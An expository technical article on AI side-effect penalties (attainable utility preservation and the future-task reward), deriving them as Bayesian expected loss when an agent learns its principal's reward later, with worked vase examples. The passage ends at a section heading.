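# Side-effect penalties as hidden assumptions about what people want: auxiliary rewards, future tasks and Bayesian expected loss

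## The two penalties and what it means to read a prior into them

In AI research, a side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task, which the task did not require and the people who set it would not have wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the shortest path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward does not depend on the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room holds too many things a robot can damage for anyone to list them all in advance.

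Several methods are meant to spare designers that list by adding to the agent's reward a general term that discourages any kind of disruption. Two of them measure disruption by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an action for changing the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which designers can pick at random. The future-task reward gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete a randomly drawn task after the current one ends.

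Neither penalty is defined by what people want. Yet someone who did not know what an employer wanted, and expected to find out later, would have good reason to act much as the penalties encourage, for example by leaving the vase standing in case the employer wanted flowers in it. This raises the question of whether each penalty can be derived as the loss an agent should expect when it is unsure what its principal (the person it works for) wants and will learn this later. If so, each penalty contains a hidden assumption about what people are likely to want, and we can ask whether that assumption is reasonable.

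The methods are still in use. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an AUP-style penalty in a design for agents that accept correction, and ranks it above the task so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces current guards for language-model agents back to side-effect penalties. These agents act by calling software tools, and the guards block calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

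### States, rewards and attainable value

Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts to collect numerical reward. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives $n$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^n$. These parts together form a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

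The robot starts on square A. Its goal, square C, is two steps ahead, and the vase stands on square B, between them. A detour around the vase takes four steps. The robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching C, where the task ends, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Driving through the vase is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the detour $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so the policy with the highest discounted reward breaks the vase.

The *attainable value* of a state, $V_R(s)$, is the largest total discounted reward that an agent could collect from that state under a given reward function $R$ by following the best possible policy. It is also called attainable utility or optimal value. For the robot on A, it is 0.81. The Q-function $Q_R(s,a)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from $s$ if it takes action $a$ first and then acts as well as possible. If the robot does nothing for one step (the *no-op*)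 and then drives through the vase, it gets $0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 0.73$, which is its Q-value for the no-op.

The reward for reaching C is a *proxy reward*, the function that the designer actually wrote down. The *true reward*, which the agent does not know, would express everything the principal wants, vases included. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides a reward function into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should behave whatever its task is. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right. The environment part has to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task, and a side-effect penalty is a rough substitute for it.

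### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a finite set of *auxiliary rewards* $R_1, R_2, \dots$ alongside the proxy reward $R$. The auxiliary rewards do not set the agent's task. They serve only to measure what it could still achieve, and in the experiments a random number generator supplied them. The agent then maximises

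$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{no-op})\right|}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

where $Q_i$ is the Q-function for auxiliary reward $R_i$. Inside the sum, the formula compares how well the agent could pursue $R_i$ after taking action $a$ with how well it could pursue $R_i$ after doing nothing for a step. The bars discard the sign of the difference, so that a gain in ability counts exactly as much as a loss of the same size. SCALE is usually the sum of the no-op values, $\sum_i Q_i(s,\text{no-op})$, and dividing by it turns the total into a fraction of what the agent could achieve anyway. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much proxy reward that fraction costs.

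For example, suppose the robot has two auxiliary rewards. One gives a reward of 1 for moving the vase to a shelf, which takes three steps from the square on either side of the vase and one more step for each square further away. The other gives a reward of 1 for reaching a charging point one step beyond C. If the robot does nothing on A, both jobs are four steps from completion, and each Q-value is $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. If it drives into the vase, the shelf job becomes impossible and its value falls to 0, while the charging point is now closer and its value rises to $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The changes are $-0.656$ and $+0.073$. Their absolute values add up to 0.729, which is 56% of the SCALE of 1.312. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for the move is 0.37. The first step of the detour lowers both values slightly, and its penalty is 0.067.

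The discounted total up to arrival is now about 0.37 for the direct path and 0.41 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. Oddly, though, the penalty also applies to the detour's last two steps, which bring the robot closer to both the shelf job and the charging point. Both of its abilities improve, and the penalty still takes off about 0.07 for each step.

Lindner and colleagues describe such methods by three design choices. The *baseline* is the state or course of events against which the agent's effects are measured. In AUP, it is the result of taking a no-op from the agent's current state. The *deviation function* turns a difference from the baseline into a penalty. AUP uses the absolute change, but a designer could instead keep the sign or count only decreases. The *weight* sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task reward. Each choice might contain a hidden assumption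 about what people want.

### The future-task reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, begin with a reason why side effects matter at all: people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards, and nobody will reset the environment first. A robot that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. Their basic method adds to the reward for the current task

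$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

where $i$ runs over possible future tasks, $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $V_i(s)$ is the attainable value for task $i$ if the agent starts on it from state $s$. The sum is therefore an average of attainable value over the tasks that might come next. Each future task pays 1 for reaching one particular goal state and nothing anywhere else (a *state-indicator reward*), so its value is simply $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps needed to get there, averaged over chance where the environment is random. The number $\beta$ expresses how much future tasks matter relative to the current one.

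The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is terminal, meaning that the current task ends there, and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. It relies on a common reinterpretation of discounting, in which the current task has a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step, instead of later reward counting for less. Under this interpretation, the agent collects the value of a future task exactly when the current task ends, either because the agent has finished it or because time has run out.

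Suppose the robot's only possible future tasks are the shelf job and the charging point, and that they are equally likely. (Krakovna and colleagues instead spread the probability evenly over every state of the environment.) If the robot reaches C with the vase intact, it can expect $(0.729 + 0.9)/2 \approx 0.81$ from the next task, compared with 0.45 if the vase is broken. The detour then has a higher total of proxy reward and bonus than the other route once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.51.

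Unlike AUP, this calculation does not penalize the agent for getting closer to things. The basic future-task reward has no baseline and no absolute value, so more ability always means more reward. Krakovna and colleagues later add a baseline to stop the agent from interfering with events that would reduce its options, such as a person eating food that some future task might involve.

### What it means to read a prior into a penalty

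The notion of an implicit prior comes from statistics, where ridge regression is the textbook case. Suppose a statistician predicts outcomes $y$ from measurements $X$ with a weighted sum $Xw$, and has to choose the weights $w$. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error. With few data and many weights the result is erratic, and ridge regression steadies it by adding a penalty on large weights:

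$$\text{minimise}\quad \|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

As it stands this is a practical device, with no beliefs in it. Now suppose that the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and that before seeing any data the statistician believed each weight to be a draw from a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $\tau^2$. That second belief is a *prior*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, and taking the negative logarithm of the product gives

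$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|y - Xw\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying this by $2\sigma^2$ gives the ridge formula with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. Ridge regression therefore picks the weights that are most probable, given the data, for someone with this prior. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) gives the same derivation and adds the limiting case of a flat prior, which favors no weights over others and leads back to ordinary least squares.

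Reading a penalty as a prior makes it open to criticism. The tuning parameter $\lambda$ corresponds to a belief about how large the weights are compared with the noise, and that belief may be unreasonable for the problem at hand. The value the penalty pulls the weights towards corresponds to a belief about where they are centred. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) observes that ridge regression assumes every weight is centred on zero, which reflects ignorance more than knowledge, and that a statistician who knows better can pull the weights towards another target. AUP similarly pulls the agent's abilities towards their no-op values, and one can ask what makes those values a good target.

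But a match between formulas shows only which beliefs would justify a penalty, not that anybody holds them. Many people use ridge regression because it predicts well on new data, without having any belief about whether the coefficients are Gaussian. The same penalty can also correspond to more than one prior. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, a paper in signal processing, argues that reading a penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior is one of several equally acceptable Bayesian interpretations. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) shows that the same penalised solution can be the most probable value under one prior and the average value under another. We can therefore infer a belief from a formula only after specifying how the person is assumed to use that belief, such as by choosing the most probable value or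 the average.

The ridge recipe does not carry over directly to side-effect penalties. In ridge regression, the penalty comes from the logarithm of a prior over the weights, which are also what the statistician is choosing. An agent chooses actions, but its uncertainty is about reward functions. The relevant quantity is therefore an expected loss, which is how much worse off the principal would be after the action, averaged over the reward functions the principal might have and weighted by their probability. A penalty with a useful implicit prior should equal that average, or at least lead to the same choices.

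### How the question arose

Amodei and colleagues suggested something like this in 2016, when they listed "reward uncertainty" among half a dozen ideas for avoiding side effects. The agent would have a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function, chosen so that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. They reasoned that the world already suits people fairly well, so "a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good". They offered no formula, and noted that somebody would still have to define the baseline from which to count changes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, describes the proposal as having the agent treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one, and mentions promising results on toy problems.

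That proposal rests on the belief that change is bad because things are good now. In the two ability-based methods, the harm is instead the loss of options, and this reasoning would apply just as well to an agent in a mediocre world.

Alexander Turner first presented AUP in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, by analogy with regularisation, of which ridge regression is one example. A statistical model that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data. Turner argued that, similarly, an agent that shapes the world too closely to an incomplete reward function leaves it badly suited to any other. The post also explains why gains in ability count as impact. If a bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, then an impact in general is a change in that ability, in either direction. On this account, an agent that greatly increases its own power has had a large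 impact, even if it has closed off no options.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the motivation sounded very much like being uncertain about the utility function and averse to risk. He compared it to inverse reward design, a method in which the agent treats the designer's reward as evidence about the true one and avoids risks in situations the evidence doesn't cover. But he wrote that the method itself felt nothing like that, especially because it penalises *increases* in the ability to pursue other goals. On its face, the objection is hard to answer. If the robot might later be ordered to go to the charging point, being closer to it is an advantage, and no amount of uncertainty about future orders seems to change that.

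The 2019 paper described the uncertainty much more definitely, which sharpened the problem. Turner and colleagues treated specifying a reward as an iterated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent computes a policy for it and starts to act, the designers correct the reward when they see what goes wrong, and the cycle repeats. A good agent minimises regret over the whole game, where regret is the shortfall from what it could have achieved for the correct reward had it known that reward from the start. A robot that goes to the wrong place in the first round adds little regret, but one that wrecks expensive equipment spoils every later round, however good the correction. On the podcast AXRP, Turner called this framing the paper's second big contribution, alongside the method itself.

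Turner and colleagues write that, "loosely speaking", the weight $\lambda$ expresses how far the designers think the proxy reward may be wrong. Yet they kept the absolute value in the formula, which penalises gains in the agent's ability to pursue a reward as well as losses. They concede that this looks confusing, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at pursuing the correct reward. Their defence is that the designers must also remain able to correct the reward, which concerns the designers' power over the agent rather than doubt about what they want.

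### What a derivation has to supply

Turning the iterated game into a derivation first requires a *reward prior*, a probability distribution over what the true reward might be. For the vase robot, it would assign probabilities to whether the principal cares about the vase, and how much relative to other things. A list of auxiliary rewards is not yet a reward prior. AUP uses its auxiliary rewards to measure side effects, and Turner and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the correct reward is among them. A derivation has to treat these rewards, or rewards drawn from some underlying distribution, as candidates for the true reward.

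Reading a prior into a penalty also requires a model of when the agent learns the true reward, because the value of keeping an option open depends on whether it will later be used. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes the two extremes. If the agent never learns the true reward, it can do no better than maximise the average of all the reward functions it considers possible, and keeping options open has no value of its own. If it learns the true reward before acting, it never acts under uncertainty about the reward and so has no need for that caution. Side-effect penalties can only make sense between these extremes, and their strength ought to depend on when the agent learns the true reward.

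The 2022 paper also assumes that, after the correction, the agent knows the true reward completely and follows an optimal policy for that reward. Under that assumption, attainable value is the right measure of what an action has preserved. If the agent would make mistakes after the correction, or if people had lost the means to instruct it by then, attainable value would overstate what was left.

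Finally, the penalty's formula, including its baseline, deviation function and weight, has to come out as the result of the derivation. This rules out simply adopting a prior that assigns probability 1 to $R_{\text{AUP}}$, itself a reward function, being the true reward. AUP would be rational under that prior, but the prior contains no uncertainty, makes no use of the later correction, and explains nothing. The 2022 paper does derive a trade-off between average reward and attainable value from the ingredients above, but it acknowledges having "not derived any existing approaches as solutions" and describes the choice of baseline and deviation function as still "more of an art than a science".

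## Deriving the value of options from a later correction

In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues start from an assistance game, which models a person and a machine assistant that share a goal. Both can see the full state of the world, but only the person knows the true reward function. The assistant has only the reward prior $\mathcal{D}$ to go on and tries to collect as much true reward as it can. Turner and colleagues then restrict how the person can help. In their *delayed specification* assistance game, the person communicates nothing until announcing the complete reward function at a random time step $t$.

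Their everyday examples do not involve side effects. An Uber driver between fares does not yet know where the next customer will be, so the driver should wait near many likely customers. Before customers arrive, a restaurant's cooks do not know what people will order, so they prepare for a range of likely orders. In both cases the instruction comes late but is perfectly clear.

Several simplifications make the game solvable. The true reward depends only on the state of the world, and the person's announcement has no physical effect. The agent cannot affect when the correction comes and has no other way to learn what the person wants. Turner and colleagues admit that this picture of the person is simplistic, though they think it fits many real situations.

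*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) studies agents that learn about their surroundings by acting in them. In its example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. It can eat the weed for a guaranteed reward of 21, or give up 5 to look at a neighbouring bush, which has something better on it one time in ten. A rational caterpillar weighs that loss against the use it could make of what it finds. *BAMDP Shaping* therefore splits the value of a situation into the value of the information gathered so far and the "value of opportunity", which is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learnt nothing yet. In the delayed specification game, the agent cannot learn more about the reward until the correction, so all it can do about its ignorance is get into a good position before then.

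### What a policy is worth before the correction

Once the agent knows the true reward function $R$, it can do no better than follow an optimal policy for $R$. It still needs a rule for how to act until then, which Turner and colleagues call a *prefix policy*, $\pi$.

Suppose that the correction comes at step $t$. Before that, the prefix policy takes the agent through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$, and the agent collects the true reward of each of them, although it does not know how much that is. At step $t$ it is in state $s_t$, hears $R$, and from there on collects the attainable value $V_R(s_t)$. The discounted total is

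$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^t V_R(s_t).$$

The agent does not know $R$, so it has to average this total over the reward prior. The prefix policy cannot depend on $R$, because the agent has not heard it yet. The same policy therefore leads to the same states, or the same probabilities of states, whatever the true reward happens to be. Averaging turns each $R(s_i)$ into the mean reward $\bar{R}(s_i)$, and turns $V_R(s_t)$ into the *average attainable value*

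$$V_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R(s)\right].$$

Averaging also over the time of the correction and over any chance in the environment gives the value of the prefix policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i) + \gamma^t V_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t)\right].$$

The paper's Theorem 2.7 shows, in essence, that a good agent collects mean reward until the correction and tries to be in a state with a high average attainable value when the correction comes.

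The policy that maximizes $J$ also minimizes expected loss. The agent's loss is the amount by which it falls short of $V_R(s_0)$, which it could have collected had it known $R$ from the start. The average of $V_R(s_0)$ is the same for every policy, so a higher $J$ means a lower expected loss.

Average attainable value looks as if it might be just the attainable value of the mean reward. It is usually higher. Write $V^\pi_R(s)$ for the reward that a particular policy $\pi$ collects from $s$ when the reward function is $R$. Then

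$$V_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_R\left[\max_\pi V^\pi_R(s)\right] \;\geq\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^\pi_R(s)\right] = V_{\bar{R}}(s).$$

On the left, the agent is told the reward function before it chooses a policy, while on the right it must choose a single policy for all the reward functions. The difference between the two sides is the value of knowing the reward function to an agent in state $s$. This difference is zero if one policy is optimal for every reward function in the prior, since being told the reward function would then not change what the agent does.

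### POWER, a rescaled version

Turner and colleagues state their theorem in terms of a quantity called POWER, which is average attainable value with two adjustments. It comes from work on a different question. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, and needed a measure of power to ask this precisely. They took up a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and average attainable value is a natural way to measure that. But it includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They therefore subtracted the current reward and rescaled the rest:

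$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end receives the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average reward, ½. If it can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and remain there, its POWER is the average of the larger of two random rewards, ⅔. If it can visit the neighbouring state but not remain there, it can collect that state's reward only every other step, and its POWER lies in between, at about 0.59 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

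These figures depend on the prior. If the prior put all its weight on a reward function that gives reward only in the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER of any state, as the 2019 paper points out. So an agent that maximises average attainable value keeps open only the options that the prior makes likely to be wanted.

Substituting POWER into the formula for $J$, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$, gives Theorem 2.7 in its published form:

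$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t)\right].$$

The sum of mean rewards now runs up to step $t$ instead of $t-1$, which doesn't change any decision. The extra term appears because POWER leaves out the reward of the state in which the agent receives the correction.

Turner and colleagues describe two special cases. If the mean reward is the same in every state, as it is when the prior treats the states' rewards as independent and identically distributed, no state is better than another in itself, so the agent maximizes only its POWER at the correction. If POWER is the same in every state, the agent can ignore its options and maximize mean reward. Most interesting environments fall between these cases, so the agent has to trade mean reward against options at a rate that depends on when it expects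 the correction.

### A constant chance of correction

So far, the correction can come at any time, as long as the agent cannot influence when. With an arbitrary timetable, the best prefix policy depends on the current time step. For example, a robot that knows the person will speak at step 10 can wander off for a while and return to a well-placed spot by then.

The results become much simpler if the correction has the same probability $p$, the *correction rate*, at every step. The waiting time then has a geometric distribution with an average of $1/p$ steps. Turner and colleagues justify this choice by supposing that the designers know only how long a correction takes on average. Of all distributions over whole numbers of steps with that average, the geometric one has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond the average. It is also the only memoryless one,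 which means that an agent that has waited 100 steps without a correction faces the same prospects as it did at the beginning. The agent can therefore choose its actions based only on the current state.

With a constant correction rate, the probability that the agent is still waiting after step $i$ is $(1-p)^i$, and the probability that the correction comes exactly at step $i$ is $(1-p)^{i-1}p$, counting from step 1. Putting these into the formula for $J$, and leaving out the expectation over states to keep it readable, we get

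$$J(\pi) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i(1-p)^i\,\bar{R}(s_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i(1-p)^{i-1}p\,V_{\mathcal{D}}(s_i).$$

Now multiply both sides by $1-p$. Every term from step 1 onwards then contains the same factor, $[(1-p)\gamma]^i$, and we can collect them:

$$(1-p)J(\pi) = (1-p)\bar{R}(s_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\left[(1-p)\gamma\right]^i\left[(1-p)\bar{R}(s_i) + p\,V_{\mathcal{D}}(s_i)\right].$$

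The agent cannot change its starting state, so it can ignore the term for $s_0$. What it has to maximise is the sum, and the sum is just the discounted total of an ordinary reward function

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,V_{\mathcal{D}}(s)$$

with $(1-p)\gamma$ as the discount factor. This is Theorem 2.9.

When the agent arrives in a state, it learns the true reward with probability $p$ and can then obtain that state's average attainable value. Otherwise it receives the mean reward and continues to wait. The discount factor is smaller than $\gamma$ because the agent takes each further step under the prefix policy only if the correction has not yet come. Any plan that somebody may interrupt at each step has to discount its later steps in this way, though Turner and colleagues report that the smaller discount factor surprised them.

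The theorem also makes the game much easier to solve. An agent that lacks some information generally faces a partially observable Markov decision process, for which no efficient general method is known. Here the hidden information enters only through two averages, and once the designers have computed those, they can use the standard methods for an ordinary Markov decision process. Computing $V_{\mathcal{D}}$ may still take a lot of work, because it requires an optimal policy for each reward function in the prior, or at least for a large sample of them.

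### The same result written as a penalty

Dividing $R'$ by $1-p$ gives $\bar{R}(s) + \frac{p}{1-p}V_{\mathcal{D}}(s)$, which is mean reward plus a bonus for average attainable value. AUP has a penalty instead, and a no-op to compare with. Turner and colleagues bring the two closer together by introducing a baseline. Let $s_i^{\varnothing}$ be the state the world would have reached by step $i$ if the agent had followed some fixed policy from the start, such as doing nothing. Proposition 3.3 then states that a prefix policy solves the game if it is optimal, at discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$, for the reward

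$$\bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\right] - V_R(s_i)\right].$$

This closely resembles AUP, with mean reward in place of the proxy reward. The weight is the probability that the agent learns the true reward at any given step.

The baseline, however, has no effect on what the agent does. Added up over time, its contribution to the value of a policy is

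$$-\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i}\left[(1-p)\gamma\right]^i\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\mathcal{D}}(s_i^{\varnothing})\right],$$

and this contains only the starting state, the prior, the correction rate and the fixed policy. None of these depends on what the agent chooses. The baseline therefore takes the same number off the value of every policy and leaves their order as it was. Indeed, the proof in the paper introduces the baseline by subtracting a constant. Nor does the fixed policy have to be inaction. The designers could compare the robot with an imaginary robot that spends the day smashing crockery, and the real one would behave exactly as before.

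AUP's baseline does not cancel in this way, for two reasons. First, AUP takes the absolute value of the difference, so its baseline cannot be separated from the rest as it can in Proposition 3.3, which keeps the sign. Second, AUP measures from a no-op in the agent's *current* state, which depends on what the agent has already done. Once the robot has broken the vase, doing nothing leaves it broken, so AUP penalizes the breakage only at the step where it happens, while the penalty in Proposition 3.3 recurs at every step until the correction. The game thus supports a bonus for average attainable value, which resembles a penalty for departing from a baseline only because of how it is written.

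The weight $p/(1-p)$ goes to zero as $p$ goes to zero. It is 1/99 when $p$ is 0.01 and 1/999 when $p$ is 0.001. A lower correction rate does raise the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$ towards $\gamma$, so the penalty runs for longer, but for a permanent loss such as a broken vase this does not make up for the smaller weight. An agent that expects a late correction should therefore take less care to preserve its options. The paper also wrongly states that $p/(1-p)$ goes to infinity, and infers that AUP becomes more conservative the later the correction is likely to come. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the same results and repeats the statement.

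### If the correction never comes

At a correction rate of zero, average attainable value drops out of the formula and the agent maximises mean reward. This case was understood long before the game was. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir considered a learner that watches an expert, forms a probability distribution over the reward functions the expert might be pursuing, and must then commit to one policy. They proved that the learner minimises its expected loss by following the optimal policy for the mean reward function under that distribution.

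The proof depends on the fact that, for a fixed policy, value is a linear function of reward. A policy leads the agent to visit each state some discounted number of times, and its value is each state's reward multiplied by that number, added up over all states. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^\pi_R(s)\right] = V^\pi_{\bar{R}}(s).$$

The loss is $V_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s)$, and the learner cannot affect $V_R(s)$. To minimize the average loss, it must maximize $V^\pi_{\bar{R}}(s)$, which means acting as if the mean reward were the true one.

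Even the best policy has an expected loss of $V_{\mathcal{D}}(s) - V_{\bar{R}}(s)$, which is the earlier gap between choosing a policy after hearing the reward and choosing it before. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses this quantity to select the maze in which a human expert demonstrates a task. The learner picks the maze where its best policy is likely to fall furthest short of what someone who knew the reward could achieve, because a demonstration there should be the most informative.

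An agent that minimises expected loss and never learns anything further acts on the mean of its reward prior, however wide that prior is. This runs against the common intuition that an agent unsure of what people want should be careful for that reason alone. The agent will leave the vase alone only if breaking things is bad on average under its prior, as in the proposal of Amodei and colleagues, and it would be just as cautious if it were certain that the mean reward was the true one. Keeping options open has value of its own only when the agent expects to learn more.

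The agent also has to learn in time. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) makes this precise for agents that can switch plans partway through. Being able to switch helps only if the agent observes something, before the irreversible outcome, that changes which continuation is best. If all the futures that have not yet gone wrong look the same to the agent when it has to choose, a branching plan is no better than the better of the two fixed plans. In the vase example, the announcement would have to come while the vase is still whole, and it would have to be able to change what the robot does with the vase.

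### A vase that is worth nothing on average

The following example combines these results. A robot can take a shortcut that breaks a vase or a detour that doesn't. The shortcut is worth 1 more unit of reward. With probability 0.1, the principal wants the robot to use the vase for flowers because guests are coming, and using it is worth 50 units. With probability 0.1, using it is worth −50 units because the vase is an heirloom that nobody should touch. Otherwise, using it is worth nothing. The mean reward for using the vase is therefore zero.

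If the vase is intact when the robot learns the true reward, the robot uses it in the one case in ten where that is worth 50 and leaves it alone in all other cases. The intact vase is thus worth $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ at the correction, and a broken one is worth nothing. To compare this with the 1 unit that the shortcut gains now, we need to discount it by the time until the correction. With a constant correction rate, the average discount is

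$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^t\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{t-1}p\,\gamma^t = \frac{p\gamma}{1-(1-p)\gamma}.$$

This can be read as the discounted chance of a correction, and the expected loss from breaking the vase is 5 times as much. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it comes to the following:

| Correction rate $p$ | Average wait (steps) | Discounted chance of correction | Expected loss from breaking the vase | Better route |
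|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 4.5 | detour |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 | 2.5 | detour |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.45 | shortcut |
| 0 | never corrected | 0 | 0 | shortcut |

The two routes are equally good at a correction rate of about 0.0025, or one correction in 400 steps. The robot's beliefs about the vase are the same in every row, and only its beliefs about when it will hear from the principal differ.

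The penalty form gives the same answer. At $p = 0.01$ the weight is 1/99, so a broken vase adds a penalty of $5/99 \approx 0.051$ at each step from step 1 onwards. With a discount factor of $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$, these penalties add up to 2.5.

In the last row, the robot does best by breaking the vase, even though the vase has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 50. Ignoring delays, someone who knew the true reward could expect 5.9 units: 50 from the flowers in one case out of ten, and 1 from the shortcut in the other nine. The robot gets 1 if it takes the shortcut, so its expected loss is 4.9. If it takes the detour, the vase stays intact, but the robot doesn't know whether to use it. Using the vase is worth 0 on average and leaving it alone is worth 0, so the robot has given up the 1 unit from the shortcut for no gain, and its expected loss rises to 5.9.

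Risk aversion, which Rohin Shah suspected was behind AUP, would not protect the vase in this example. A risk-averse robot that will never learn more would not use an intact vase, because using it might bring a loss of 50. Since the vase matters only if it is used, a vase that nobody will ever use is worth as much broken as whole.

Changing the prior shows where the 5 units come from. Suppose that the vase is not an heirloom, and that using it is worth 50 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. An intact vase is still worth 5 on average at the correction, but the robot doesn't need the correction, because using the vase straight away is also worth 5 on average. Learning the true reward would at most let the robot avoid using the vase for no reward. The gap $V_{\mathcal{D}} - V_{\bar{R}}$, which measures the value of learning the reward, is therefore 5 under the original prior and 0 under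 this one.

The result also depends on the size of the extreme values. If they were +5 and −5 instead of +50 and −50, the mean would still be zero, but an intact vase would be worth only 0.5 at the correction. The robot would then take the shortcut at every correction rate. A designer who wants a cautious robot has to assume both that the principal's wishes vary a lot and that the principal will make them known fairly soon.

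### Whether any existing method solves the game

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three results yields an existing side-effect penalty. They claim only that the reward in Proposition 3.3 "looks somewhat similar" to AUP. They suggest that existing methods may produce prefix policies that do reasonably well under many different priors, which would be useful because designers find it hard to write down a prior. To support this, they score AUP on reward functions that the agent never saw in training. Such a test can only show that AUP does well in particular environments. They ask others to prove conditions under which AUP solves a delayed specification game, or to change AUP so that it does.

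Nobody seems to have worked on this. Lidayan and colleagues have a similar idea, since they also interpret designers' extra rewards as statements about value under a prior. They argue that a bonus for being near a goal compensates for an agent starting out too pessimistic about the states around the goal, and that a penalty for surprising events compensates for one starting out too optimistic about risky states. But their classification of existing methods does not cover AUP or the future-task reward, and their agents learn from experience instead of from a person who announces the reward.

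The closest result to a derivation is for a different method, in which an assistant maximises a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly the person's actions influence what happens later. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, for a discount factor close enough to 1, maximising empowerment guarantees a minimum for the square of the average reward the person achieves. The average is over all ways of dividing a fixed total reward among the states, each equally likely. The paper allows this distribution to stand for a prior over what the person wants, and in that respect the theorem does what a derivation of AUP would have to do. It still falls short of Theorem 2.9, because a guaranteed minimum does not make empowerment the best thing to maximise. It also involves no correction, because the person knows the reward from the start and acts on it. The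 assistant preserves the *person's* options and never needs to be told the reward.

Other recent work takes caution as a starting point. The proofs in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* hold for any auxiliary rewards that differ enough from the agent's other objectives, so a reader cannot infer from the design what the agent believes people want. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about machines that care for people as a mother cares for a child, describes AUP and the future-task method as using an auxiliary reward to protect the agent's own options. The proposal replaces that reward with a constraint on harm to the person being cared for.

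Turner and colleagues describe one existing method, the future-task approach of Krakovna and colleagues, as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9 for their game. In this special case, the reward prior makes every state-indicator reward equally likely.

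## What the future-task reward assumes people will want

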